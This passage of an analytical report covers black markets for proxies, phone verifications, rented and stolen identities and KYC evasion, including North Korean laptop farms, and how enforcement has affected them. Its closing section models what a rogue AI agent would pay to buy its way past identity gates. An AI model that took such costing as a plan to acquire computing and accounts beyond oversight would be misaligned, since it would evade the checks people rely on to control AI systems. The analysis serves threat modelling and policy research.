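Security researchers have better evidence that serious attackers are among the customers. In one week of January 2026, Google counted more than 550 threat groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, using addresses it had identified as IPIDEA exit nodes. In one week that June, it counted 316 clusters of attackers using suspected NetNut exit nodes. Their activities included password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

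These counts cover only attackers that Google tracks, and they don't measure those attackers' share of the traffic. Because networks share devices, a group seen on an IPIDEA exit node may have bought access from another brand. The difference between 550 and 316 is therefore weak evidence of which service criminals preferred.

A provider that wanted to exclude abusive customers would have trouble identifying them by their traffic. It can see which site a customer visits, but encryption usually hides what the customer does there, and a price check and a fraudulent purchase may involve the same shop. Lumen found that the botnet-backed services offering volume discounts did little or no monitoring.

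A website has the opposite problem, because it can see the behaviour but not who is behind the address. Huang and colleagues trained software to recognise relayed connections from their first five packets of data. It caught 93% of them, and about 93% of the connections it flagged were relayed. If the test data were evenly split between relayed and ordinary connections, the software also flagged about 7% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, on a site where one connection in 100 came through a proxy, about eight in nine flagged connections would belong to ordinary visitors. Even when a flag was correct, the site couldn't tell from it whether the proxy customer was checking prices or stealing an account.

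## Document and face checks: forged, borrowed and rented identities

If a customer's connection reveals little, a service can ask who the customer is. Banks are required to ask, as are phone companies in many countries, which gives SIM farms a reason to register cards in other people's names. Some proposals for governing AI would require the same of sellers of computing power.

### What a KYC check compares

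A remote identity check of a person usually has three parts. Software or a clerk examines an image of an identity document for signs of forgery, checks that its photograph matches a selfie or short video of the customer, and compares the name, birth date and address with records such as credit files and sanctions lists. The second part often includes a "liveness" test, meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. For a company, the bank looks at registration papers and asks who the real owners are.

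Sometimes the check accepts something false, such as a forged passport or a computer-generated face. Better tools reduce these errors, but forgers can also work from many scans of real documents. McConvey (2026) reports in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that in September 2026 someone was offering more than 170 million scans of identity documents, allegedly from a breach at the scanning company IDScan.net. A scan of a real document gives a forger a name that matches the records, but not the face.

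Better document and face checks don't help when a real person lends, sells or rents out their identity. Even a check that never accepted a forgery or confused two faces would pass that person, because their document and face are genuine. The check shows whose identity it is, but the bank also needs to know who will control the account afterward, and comparing documents can't establish that.

A customer can also hide behind a real company, with genuine papers, that they secretly control. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a case that combined this with a rented name. In December 2009 Thai forces found 35 tons of North Korean weapons, bound for Iran, on a cargo plane in Bangkok. The company that had hired the plane had one director, Lu Zhang, who worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that sets up companies had paid her $15 for each document she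 signed, and she was the director of scores of other companies. A New Zealand court convicted her of giving false addresses but found that she knew nothing of the other crimes. When the book came out, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment.

### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

More than 180 countries have committed to an international standard that requires the authorities to be able to find a company's real owner. In practice this depends on the firms that form companies asking their customers for identification. In the early 2010s, Findley and colleagues tested whether the firms did so, without buying any companies. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email they asked for a company, mentioned taxes, liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the firm would need.

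The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the writer was a consultant from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, the writer was a government-procurement consultant in a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, the writer worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country chosen for its association with terrorist financing. Other versions cited the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

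A reply counted as fully compliant only if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of all replies, 48% fell short of international rules: in 22% the firm asked for no identity document, and in 26% it asked for identification that is easier to fake.

The researchers also calculated how many firms, on average, a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without requiring identification. This number corresponds to 1/s in the effective-cost formula, except that each attempt is an email rather than a purchase.

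| Version of the email | International firms | US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Cited the rules | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Mentioned penalties | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Offered extra payment | 16.6 | not tested |

Firms were more cautious with the suspected terrorist financier, but he would still have needed fewer than 20 emails. The corruption risk made almost no difference. Offering to pay extra did not make anonymous companies easier to get, but it reduced the share of firms that demanded certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, significantly reduced the number of anonymous offers.

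About half of the international emails and 77% of the American ones got no answer. To test whether firms were using silence to turn away suspicious customers, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to those that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than nine in ten ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

Compliance was lowest in developed countries, where a customer had to approach about eight firms to be offered an anonymous shell company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Only 10 of 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents. *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed companion study of 1,639 firms by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found less compliance in developed countries than in developing ones.

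*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports no improvement in a second round in 2020–21. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the decline may not be real. Between the rounds, several governments had opened public registers of company owners, but the registers didn't require proof, and Britain's included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

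A shell company is of limited use without a bank account. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed shell companies and asked banks around the world to open corporate accounts for them. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocent. The banks barely distinguished between them. The amount of money the customer promised to bring also made little difference, which led the authors to suspect that banks follow routines instead of weighing risk against reward.

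### How North Korean workers pass hiring checks

North Korea runs the best-documented programme for getting past identity gates under other people's names. In violation of sanctions, it places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies and keeps an estimated 85–90% of their earnings. Employers check documents and interview applicants on video, and some also require drug tests or fingerprints, so their checks are sometimes stricter than a bank's.

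A worker in China or Russia can't easily satisfy these checks alone. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), describes the obstacles as "physical, financial, and legal". Somebody in the United States has to receive the employer's laptop, the salary has to go into a bank account, and somebody has to pass the identity check. Paid helpers do all of this. Many keep a "laptop farm", a home where the employers' computers stay switched on while the workers operate them from abroad.

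American court cases give the scale of individual operations. In this table, the last column divides the helpers' pay by the earnings.

| Case | Identities | Employers | Earnings | Paid to helpers | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, sentenced July 2025 | 68 | 311 | over $17 million | $176,850 | 1% |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, sentenced April 2026 | at least 80 | over 100 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000, to six people | 14% |
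| Three men in Georgia and California, sentenced by March 2026 | 3 | no figure | $1.28 million | at least $59,347 | 5% |

The Chapman figures come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), except for her fees, which Fortune (2025) reported. The identities in her case and the Wangs' were mostly stolen, so the victims received nothing. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the Wangs also set up companies such as Hopana Tech, which had no staff or business, to make the workers look like employees of American firms and to collect their pay.

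The three men in the last row rented out their own names. The US Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes how they let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names and helped the workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Fingerprinting could not have exposed the arrangement if the man named on the application gave his own prints. One of the three, a serving soldier, received at least $51,397, and the others received at least $3,450 and $4,500.

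Stolen identities are also traded wholesale. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran Upworksell, a site where workers could buy or rent them, until US authorities seized it in May 2024. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid Americans to host computers in three states, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. His customers got work at 40 American companies.

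Estimates of the whole programme's revenue differ. IBM X-Force and Flare put it at about $500 million a year, according to Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026). The FBI estimated between hundreds of millions and $1 billion over five years, Fortune reported. At $500 million a year, the five-year total would be $2.5 billion.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, linked more than 130 of the workers' identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies by mid-2025, according to The Record. That is about 50 interviews per identity. Okta counted interviews, not jobs, and didn't explain how it collected the data.

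### How investigators caught them

In the published cases, much of the useful evidence turned up after the workers were hired. Huntress, a security company, investigated three accounts at an Australian healthcare organisation. Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* (2026) reports that less than half of the accounts' activity fell in business hours and that the busiest period began at 9 a.m. North Korean time. Two of the workers had submitted passports issued in the same city one day apart, and their electricity bills contained the same typing errors. Each set of papers might have passed on its own, but the investigators learned more by comparing the two.

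In other cases, investigators found evidence of the scheme in the helpers' homes. FBI agents who searched Chapman's house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops, with notes matching each one to an employer and an identity. A year later, investigators in the Wang case searched eight locations and found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices.

The organisers now run more laptop farms with fewer machines at each, so that one raid does less damage, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The latest raids, in September 2026, fit that description. Agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026), which is fewer than five per home on average.

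In July 2026 the State Department, the FBI and ten allied countries issued a joint warning, which Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, summarises for employers. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* lists warning signs for online platforms, such as several accounts opened with one identity document or a payment account in a different name. These signs catch people who reuse identities, but someone who rents a new identity and a matching bank account for each platform account would show neither. The October notice says that no single indicator is reliable and recommends repeating identity checks throughout employment. It also warns of an "unusually high" risk of flagging honest workers.

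All of this evidence comes from operations that failed or at least came to light, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many workers are still in their jobs.

### Generated faces

If software could produce a convincing live face, an impostor would not need to pay a person to appear on camera. There are few good figures on how often such software fools remote checks, and some of the strongest claims come from companies that sell a remedy. Tools for Humanity, which sells identity checks, writes that deepfakes (realistic computer-generated images or video of a person) are "causing large losses to affected companies". Even a careful count of detected deepfakes would leave out the ones that passed.

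The North Korean cases offer some indirect evidence. Fortune describes workers using AI to disguise their faces. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell that relied on AI in job interviews and on an American laptop farm. Using AI in interviews could mean generating answers as well as generating a face.

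At the same time, the FBI reports that the workers are paying more Americans to appear on camera and sit through interviews, which they would have less reason to do if generated faces passed reliably. In another case that Huntress investigated, a suspected worker at a financial company was reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room. The dating-app studio that ran its personas on Claude also needed people for video calls. These cases suggest that it was still worth paying a willing person in 2026, but they don't prove that deepfakes fail, because helpers are also needed for fingerprints, urine tests and parcels.

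If that changes, so will the economics of this gate. Stolen scans and generated faces can be copied at almost no cost, whereas people who rent out their identities have to be recruited.

### What a checked identity costs

Nobody seems to have built a version of the Cambridge index for accounts that have passed KYC, so there is no reliable market price to compare with the price of phone codes. The nearest published figures are for different products.

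*Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) examined 599 advertisements for stolen online accounts and found a median asking price of $7, with 91% between $1 and $30. Those accounts had not necessarily passed an identity check. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, according to Findley and colleagues, and forming one is legal.

Court records of what helpers were paid are a better guide to the cost of a rented person than advertisements. But the payments covered months of work, such as hosting laptops and moving money, as well as the use of a name.

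| Product | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American phone code | $0.26 on average | year to July 2025 |
| Stolen online account | $7 median asking price | 2023 study |
| Signature of a stand-in company director | $15 | by 2009 |
| Iris-based World ID | about $30, reported offers | 2023 |
| Helpers' fees per stolen identity, Chapman and Wang cases | about $2,600 and $8,750 | 2025 and 2026 sentencings |
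| Use of a person's own identity for remote work | $3,450 to $51,397 in total | sentencings by March 2026 |

The cheapest of the three men in Georgia and California cost about 13,000 times as much as an American phone code, but the buyers could afford it. Chapman's 68 identities brought in an average of $250,000 each, about a hundred times what she charged for them. In the effective-cost formula, v far exceeded p, even though p was high.

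### Selling a World ID

World ID is a digital credential meant to show that its holder is a real and unique person. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues it to people who let a device scan their irises. The scan prevents people from collecting several credentials, but it can't stop them from selling the one they have.

Reports of such sales appeared in 2023, when about 1.7 million people had signed up. According to Gizmodo, the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that buyers in China, where the company did not operate, were paying as little as $30 for iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. The company replied that people were passing on verified World IDs, not scans, but a verified ID is what a buyer would want. Biometric Update noted that BlockBeats had not established whether the offers were genuine, and that the company had found several hundred cases of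 fraud. That would be roughly one in several thousand sign-ups, counting only the cases the company detected.

According to The Conversation, speculators allegedly persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol in Worldcoin and then sell their credentials and free cryptocurrency. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports a more recent claim by the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose.

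The stakes are rising as the credential gains new uses. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes AgentKit, a tool introduced in March 2026 that lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans. In October, World began offering banks a package that includes liveness checks, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. If a bank asks for the enrolled person's face at each important step, the buyer needs the seller to stay available and willing after the sale. Without repeat checks, an agent could use proof of humanity that someone sold years ago.

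### Why a person costs more than a phone number

A SIM farm can sell one number to hundreds of platforms, and the card takes no risk and asks no questions. A person who rents out an identity has to give up time and may end up in prison. Let h be the hours of work, w the hourly wage the person expects, q the chance of being caught and D what being caught would cost. The lowest rent the person should accept is

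R = h × w + q × D

In an invented example, a person spends ten hours, valued at $20 each, and takes a 1% chance of losing $100,000. They would need $200 for their time and $1,000 for the risk, or $1,200 in total. A person who sees no risk would accept $200, or much less if they only have to sign a paper or look into a scanner. That may be why Lu Zhang charged $15 and World IDs sold for about $30.

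Many helpers also seem to underestimate the risk. Chapman charged $176,850 and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison, which works out to less than $21,000 for each year of the sentence. Prosecutions raise the price helpers charge only if potential helpers hear about them. The FBI says the organisers look for Americans under financial stress and lie to them, claiming, for example, to be Chinese nationals who need a temporary American presence.

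Renters can also talk, so a buyer who needs many identities is more exposed than one who needs a few. If each renter independently has a 2% chance of leading investigators to the buyer (another invented figure), the chance that at least one of 80 renters does so is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. The FBI reports that some organisers have threatened Americans with violence to make them keep helping.

A person who rents out their identity can usually open only a limited number of accounts at one bank before the name attracts attention, and a ban at one company may lead to bans at others. The buyer then needs to find another person, whereas a SIM farm operator can replace a blocked number by switching to another SIM card.

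Many people may be willing to rent out their identities, however. In a 2026 survey by TransUnion, one in four gig workers said they had rented or sold access to their accounts, according to Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy*. TransUnion sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, and lending a delivery account to someone who wants to work is very different from fronting for a sanctioned government. Still, delivery companies in Britain responded to similar reports by asking couriers for more face checks, so anyone using a rented account needs its owner to keep cooperating.

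## What bans, seizures and platform defences did to these markets

Delivery companies' face checks on couriers are one of many attempts to make sold or rented identities harder to use. Platforms have blocked suspicious phone numbers and closed accounts in bulk, police have raided SIM farms and proxy networks, and a few governments have outlawed parts of the trade. Announcements of these actions usually give the number of SIM cards, servers and arrests. Buyers notice the effects only while prices are higher or the product is unavailable.

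### Google's phone check

Three members of the Twitter team, Thomas, McCoy and Chris Grier, later collected the best evidence of how a platform can affect prices. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014), the researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months, examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse, and tracked the prices advertised by 14 merchants.

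Phone verification appeared to work well. A thousand Yahoo accounts cost $8, while a thousand phone-verified Google accounts cost $85 to $500, according to the slides for the paper *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. The first 2,217 Google accounts the researchers bought all arrived within two days and worked, though Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

But the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% during the study, although merchants who charged more than $150 per thousand kept their prices.

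Some merchants sold accounts for 8.5 cents each, less than the price of a SIM card (14 to 42 cents in bulk) or a verification code sent by text (about 20 cents). They must have been reusing phone numbers or getting them free, and the researchers found both. Fewer than 30% of the phone numbers were unique, and a loophole in free internet phone services gave merchants 25 verified accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. That loophole accounted for 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

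In January Google blocked the free numbers and limited all other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. The price, which had fallen 30–40%, then returned to its earlier level. It fell as merchants exploited the loophole and rose after Google closed it, though something else may have changed at the same time.

The one-account limit mattered because SIM cards are so cheap. A card used for five Google accounts adds 3 to 8 cents to the cost of each, while a card that can be used for only one adds the full 14 to 42 cents. Google could therefore multiply a merchant's SIM cost per account by five without any change in the price of a card.

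In April, three months after the change, the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. Bandwidth.com, the carrier behind most of the internet numbers, accounted for 12% of these, down from 80%. The loophole had not reopened, but merchants had switched to other numbers, including some from internet phone services that Google had not seen before, and were using them up to the permitted limit.

Google could act while shutting out relatively few legitimate users because the abuse was concentrated. Only 41% of accounts verified through Bandwidth.com were legitimate, compared with 91–99% at the other most abused carriers. Blocking one of those other carriers would have shut out at least ten legitimate users for every abuser. Thomas and colleagues recommended monitoring the black-market price of accounts, since a sudden fall may mean that a defence has stopped working.

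Twitter's mass suspension in 2013 raised the cost of a working account about tenfold, but much of the effect wore off in two weeks as merchants made new accounts. Google's change applied to every account merchants tried to open afterwards, so they couldn't avoid it by waiting.

Google still limits how many accounts one number can create, according to its help page *Verify your account*, but in December 2025 a verification code for a Google account on a Malaysian number cost 5 cents. Google's limit applies only to its own accounts, so a SIM farm can sell the same number for hundreds of other services and spread the cost of the SIM card over all of them.

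### Raids on SIM farms

Police have since seized SIM cards in very large numbers. The American rows in this table may overlap.

| Operation | SIM cards | SIM boxes | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilnius, early October 2025 | about 75,000 | nearly 200 | 2 |
| SIMCARTEL, 10 October 2025 | 40,000 | 1,200 | 7 |
| New York area, from September 2025 | about 300,000 | no figure | none when announced |
| All HSI cases, 2024 to July 2026 | over 500,000 | over 1,900 | 1 criminal, 11 administrative |

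In the SIMCARTEL operation, Latvian police closed a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Customers could use the numbers to register on more than 160 online services, according to the Latvian State Police (*Starptautiskā operācijā "SIMcartel"*). Europol said the service had helped customers create more than 49 million accounts (ITPro, *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*).

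To create that many accounts with 40,000 cards, customers would have had to use each number more than 1,200 times. If a number could verify only one account on each of the 160 services, the farm must have gone through at least 300,000 cards. The police would then have seized about an eighth of the cards it had ever used, so its operators were evidently used to replacing them.

Police also took €431,000 from bank accounts, €266,000 in cryptocurrency and four luxury cars. Excluding the cars and equipment, they seized €697,000, or about 1.4 cents for each account the service had helped create. An operator who expected one such loss for every 49 million accounts could cover it by adding 1.4 cents to the price of each account.

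Prison would be a bigger deterrent. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests. Latvian police detained five people over the service itself, and one of them was still in custody when the police announced the case.

The Lithuanian farm held more cards in fewer boxes, roughly 375 per box. A typical SIM box can't hold that many, so many of the cards were probably spares or already used up. The investigation began when the telecoms regulator reported suspected farms in Vilnius, and police then noticed unusual numbers of active prepaid cards around certain phone masts. According to Vilnius County Police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*, the suspects had travelled around Europe to buy cards from different operators.

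American agencies have seized far more SIM cards and arrested few people. In September 2025 the Secret Service found sites around New York with more than 100,000 active cards. Chen and Walker reported in *How a SIM farm threatens telecom networks* that an official suspected a foreign state might be involved. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, later put the total at about 300,000 cards, found in six vacant offices and apartments. HSToday's *Homeland Security Uncovers Massive Expansion of Telecom Plot* reports no arrests at that point. A farm in an empty office needs few visits from its owner, so a raid may find only machines.

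HSI's Operation Signal Break, which ran from 22 June to 10 July 2026, seized more than 30,000 SIM cards, according to El Financiero's *¿Qué son las granjas de tarjetas SIM?* (2026). HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles 'SIM Farms' in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown* reports that HSI disrupted 68 farms in 15 states over two and a half years and seized more than $700,000. That is about $10,000 per farm. The 11 administrative arrests were for immigration violations, and only one person faced criminal charges, over a farm that agents found in a Los Angeles home in February 2025. The people who run and profit from these farms are usually abroad.

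An HSI official told Bloomberg that the seizures force criminals to rebuild, spend more and work more slowly. That is plausible, but the official gave no figures for the extra cost or the delay. Most of the seized farms seem to have sent scam calls and texts, so losing them may have had little effect on the price of verification codes.

The Cambridge index's published averages can't show whether the European raids affected the market, because they end in July 2025, before the raids. Vendors were still offering 1.7 million Malaysian verifications in late December, ten weeks after SIMCARTEL, so the market was still open. Without an earlier figure for Malaysia, we can't tell whether stock had fallen.

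SMSActivate's reported closure that month makes later readings harder to interpret, because its customers would have had to find another vendor, which could have pushed prices up. The service had more than 200,000 monthly active users, according to verifysms, the competitor whose blog described the closure. The reason for the closure is unclear, so it would be wrong to credit the police.

### Taking down proxy networks

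Proxy networks are easier to monitor, because researchers can buy access and count the exit nodes every day.

In May 2024 the FBI dismantled the botnet behind 911 S5, a proxy service that had brought in about $99 million, according to *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* by Santos, a researcher at the security company Bitsight. By July 2026 police and technology companies had disrupted at least six more proxy services or the botnets that supplied them. The supply of home IP addresses remained enormous. Between 19 January and 15 March 2026, Santos counted 53 million of them across 30 services known for weak identity checks.

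His count happened to cover Google's action against IPIDEA, which Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) describes as both technical and legal. On 25 January, the day before the action, he found 302,238 devices infected with Vo1d malware carrying IPIDEA traffic. By 1 February he could no longer reach any IPIDEA exit nodes. He regained access about 24 days later and immediately counted 2.24 million, including nearly 300,000 infected with Vo1d.

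Google interrupted sales more than supply. It had taken IPIDEA's websites offline, so customers couldn't renew their subscriptions, and Santos lost sight of the network when his accounts ran out of prepaid traffic. The infected devices were still working. On 15 February, he counted 5.2 million exit nodes at services outside IPIDEA, of which at least 429,687 were infected with Vo1d.

Santos believes that IPIDEA's operators redirected their devices to other companies. Many devices may also have been serving several networks all along. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in competing networks, and concludes that Google removed "one storefront" and left the infrastructure in place. Bitsight and IPinfo both sell products that detect such threats, but their measurements are consistent.

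IPIDEA was still large months later, when Lumen put it at close to 10 million addresses a day.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from IPIDEA that operators who lose part of their botnet buy capacity from competitors and become resellers, so a damaged network can look healthy to its customers. Santos describes an earlier case in which Bitsight disrupted the botnet behind a service called ProxyAM in December 2023. The service then changed its name and began getting exit nodes from other providers, because its customers were leaving.

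Buying from a competitor must cost the operator more than using devices it has already infected. If it keeps its prices the same to retain customers, the takedown reduces its profit and customers pay nothing extra. The remaining devices also have to carry more traffic, which could raise wholesale prices, but neither company reports those prices.

Google therefore argued for targeting several connected providers, and in July 2026 it acted against NetNut with the FBI, Lumen and others. The FBI seized hundreds of domains. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control its devices and set Android's built-in protection to warn users and disable apps containing NetNut's code. Google claimed to have reduced NetNut's pool by millions of devices. Layer3 Intel saw the network go fully offline on 4 July, but found that 28% of its addresses were still reachable through Bright Data.

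The overlap in addresses suggests that some of the supply stayed in use after the brand was gone, though it doesn't prove that the same devices were involved. Google's automatic removal also covers only certified Android devices, and many exit nodes are cheap streaming boxes with uncertified software. Someone else could end up using those boxes unless their owners unplug them or internet providers block the servers that control them.

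SocksEscort was a better target because it ran on routers that its own operators had infected. On 11 March 2026 authorities took down 34 domains and 24 servers in seven countries and disconnected the infected routers from the service, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026). The service had about 124,000 customers. Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* reports that it had offered access to some 369,000 different IP addresses since 2020, but listed only about 8,000 routers by February 2026. The operation therefore cut off far fewer than 369,000 devices.

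US authorities froze about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. Eurojust estimated that customers had paid the service a total of more than €5 million, so the authorities may have frozen over half of its revenue. That is a much heavier loss than 1.4 cents per account. An operator who expected to lose half its revenue would have to double its prices to keep the same amount. But customers could switch to other services, where a gigabyte of traffic typically cost about $3 in early 2026, by Santos's estimate.

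### Bans and registration laws

Russia banned the registration of accounts by third parties, and by September 2025 the vendors that University of Cambridge researchers monitored had stopped selling verifications on Russian numbers. They had not resumed when the university launched its index in December. Unlike the ban, which stays in force, each seizure was a single event, and none had such a clear effect on supply.

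Russia may have been unusually well placed to enforce its ban. The researchers noted that many vendors use Russian payment systems and that their websites often read as if Russians had written them. A vendor within reach of the Russian police had good reason to drop Russian numbers and keep its other products, and vendors based in Russia did go on selling numbers from other countries. Russian numbers had been among the cheapest, at $0.08, but a British number cost only $0.02 more, so the ban mattered mainly to buyers who needed an account that looked Russian. Some sellers may still offer Russian numbers privately, where the index wouldn't find them.

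In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, according to the University of Cambridge, but it had not taken effect by December. The British average of $0.10 for the year to July 2025 therefore doesn't reflect the law's impact and will be a useful baseline. One weakness of any national ban is that SIM cards are easy to post abroad. The Latvian farm held cards from many countries, and British police have no power to search premises in Latvia.

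Mandatory SIM registration is meant to stop farms from getting cards. The results vary. Japan, Australia and Malaysia all have identity rules, but verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia and much cheaper in Malaysia. The suspects in Vilnius show one way registration fails. If one country makes cards hard to buy, a farm can buy them in another, and most platforms accept numbers from both.

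SIM registration also works only if cards are registered to the people who use them. Indian police have arrested dealers who registered cards in customers' names without their knowledge. Investigators who trace such a card find an innocent person, and the farm still has a working number.

Checks on companies that buy internet phone numbers have had a similar result. An article on Commsrisk, a website about telecoms fraud, describes resellers who pass the identity check and then sell the verified accounts to scammers. The article says some companies respond slowly to complaints, while Lumen immediately places a temporary block on a reported number and typically deals with the fraud within minutes. In the effective-cost formula, a fast response shortens L even when the identity check has failed.

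### Whether the low prices survive

One reading of this history is that these markets can survive anything. Merchants found new phone numbers after Google's change, IPIDEA was back within a month, and sellers of proxies and codes stayed in business after every raid. Even in Japan, where rules are strict and SIM cards are expensive, vendors sell a verification for about $5.

On another reading, these markets survive because enforcement is brief and SIM cards are cheap. Each raid lasted a day or a few weeks, and farms could buy new cards for much less than they had earned from the old ones. Hardly any American operators faced charges. Measures that stayed in place were more effective. Google kept its new limits, and the price of its accounts recovered. Vendors also stopped selling Russian numbers under a Russian law that remained in force.

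Google never stopped merchants from selling phone-verified accounts, but it did reverse the fall in their price. If the price had fallen by 35%, an account that sold for 9 cents at the lowest point would have cost about 14 cents after the price recovered. That adds about $500 to an order for 10,000 accounts, which could matter to a spammer with thin margins. Someone who wanted one account would have paid another 5 cents.

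Repeated seizures might have a similar effect. If police had taken €697,000 from the Latvian service for every 4.9 million accounts instead of every 49 million, the service would have lost about 14 cents per account, more than the average price of a British verification. This probably overstates the effect of frequent raids, because an operator who expected them would keep less money where police could find it. But it also leaves out the cost of new equipment and the risk of prison, which would push the price up further. No police force has yet raided farms nearly that often, so the low prices of 2025 are weak evidence of what sustained enforcement could do.

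## Whether a well-funded rogue AI agent could buy its way through

A rogue AI agent with money would pay today's prices, though sustained enforcement might eventually raise them. Identity gates would fail against it, the argument goes, because sellers already offer ways past every common gate to customers they never meet, and the expense would be small compared with what the agent has to spend on renting computers.

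### A monthly budget

No source gives a real budget for a rogue AI agent, so the sums below are illustrative. They use assumed quantities and, where available, published prices.

Suppose an operation runs 1,000 agents, each on one rented graphics processor (GPU). At an assumed $2 an hour, a GPU costs $1,460 for a month of 730 hours. Each agent also needs some ordinary accounts, residential IP addresses and one account that has passed a KYC check. If this set of identities costs $100 and lasts a month, the operation spends $1.46 million a month on computing and $100,000 on identities, so identities add about 7% to the computing bill.

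One GPU per agent is a rough guess. A model with five terabytes of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would fill more than 60 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but that single copy could serve many agents. Getting past identity gates would add less than 1% to the cost of computing if each agent needed eight GPUs, and about 55% if eight agents shared one.

At published prices, everything except the KYC-checked account costs well under $100. The table assumes that each month an agent needs ten ordinary accounts, each requiring ten CAPTCHAs and one working phone code, and uses 5 gigabytes of proxy traffic.

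| Item | Price used | Monthly cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 CAPTCHAs | $5 per thousand, July 2026 | $0.50 |
| Ten working American phone codes | $0.26 per attempt, year to July 2025, with 21% working | $12.40 |
| 5 gigabytes of residential proxy traffic | about $3 per gigabyte, early 2026 | $15.00 |
| Total | | about $28 |

That is 2% of the cost of the GPU, even with the less reliable of the two code sellers that the Cambridge researchers tried. Finished accounts tend to cost more than their components bought separately, but even twice the total would be only 4%.

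The KYC-checked account has no reliable market price. At the $30 that buyers reportedly offered for a World ID in 2023, the whole set would cost $58. The American helpers of North Korean IT workers received about $2,600 per identity in one case and $8,750 in another. If the agent had to pay that every month, the account would cost roughly two to six times as much as the GPU. But those fees covered months of work, and spread over an assumed year they come to about $220 and $730 a month, or 15% and 50% of the GPU's cost. The result therefore depends mostly on this account, and how long it lasts matters as much as its price.

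Agents could also share a single company with one bank account and use it to pay for all 1,000 GPUs. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars at most, so the KYC cost per agent would be trivial. But if the bank closed that account, none of the agents could pay for computing.

### The price at which gates would bind

An operation with a fixed budget can run fewer agents as identities get more expensive. One funded by its own earnings stops when a set of identities costs more than an agent earns after paying for computing. The next table shows both effects. The third column divides $1.56 million, the monthly cost of the original 1,000 agents, by the new monthly cost of each agent.

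| Price of a set | Added to computing cost | Agents that $1.56 million a month supports | Monthly earnings an agent needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7% | 1,000 | $1,560 |
| $1,000 | 68% | 634 | $2,460 |
| $1,460 | 100% | 534 | $2,920 |
| $10,000 | 685% | 136 | $11,460 |

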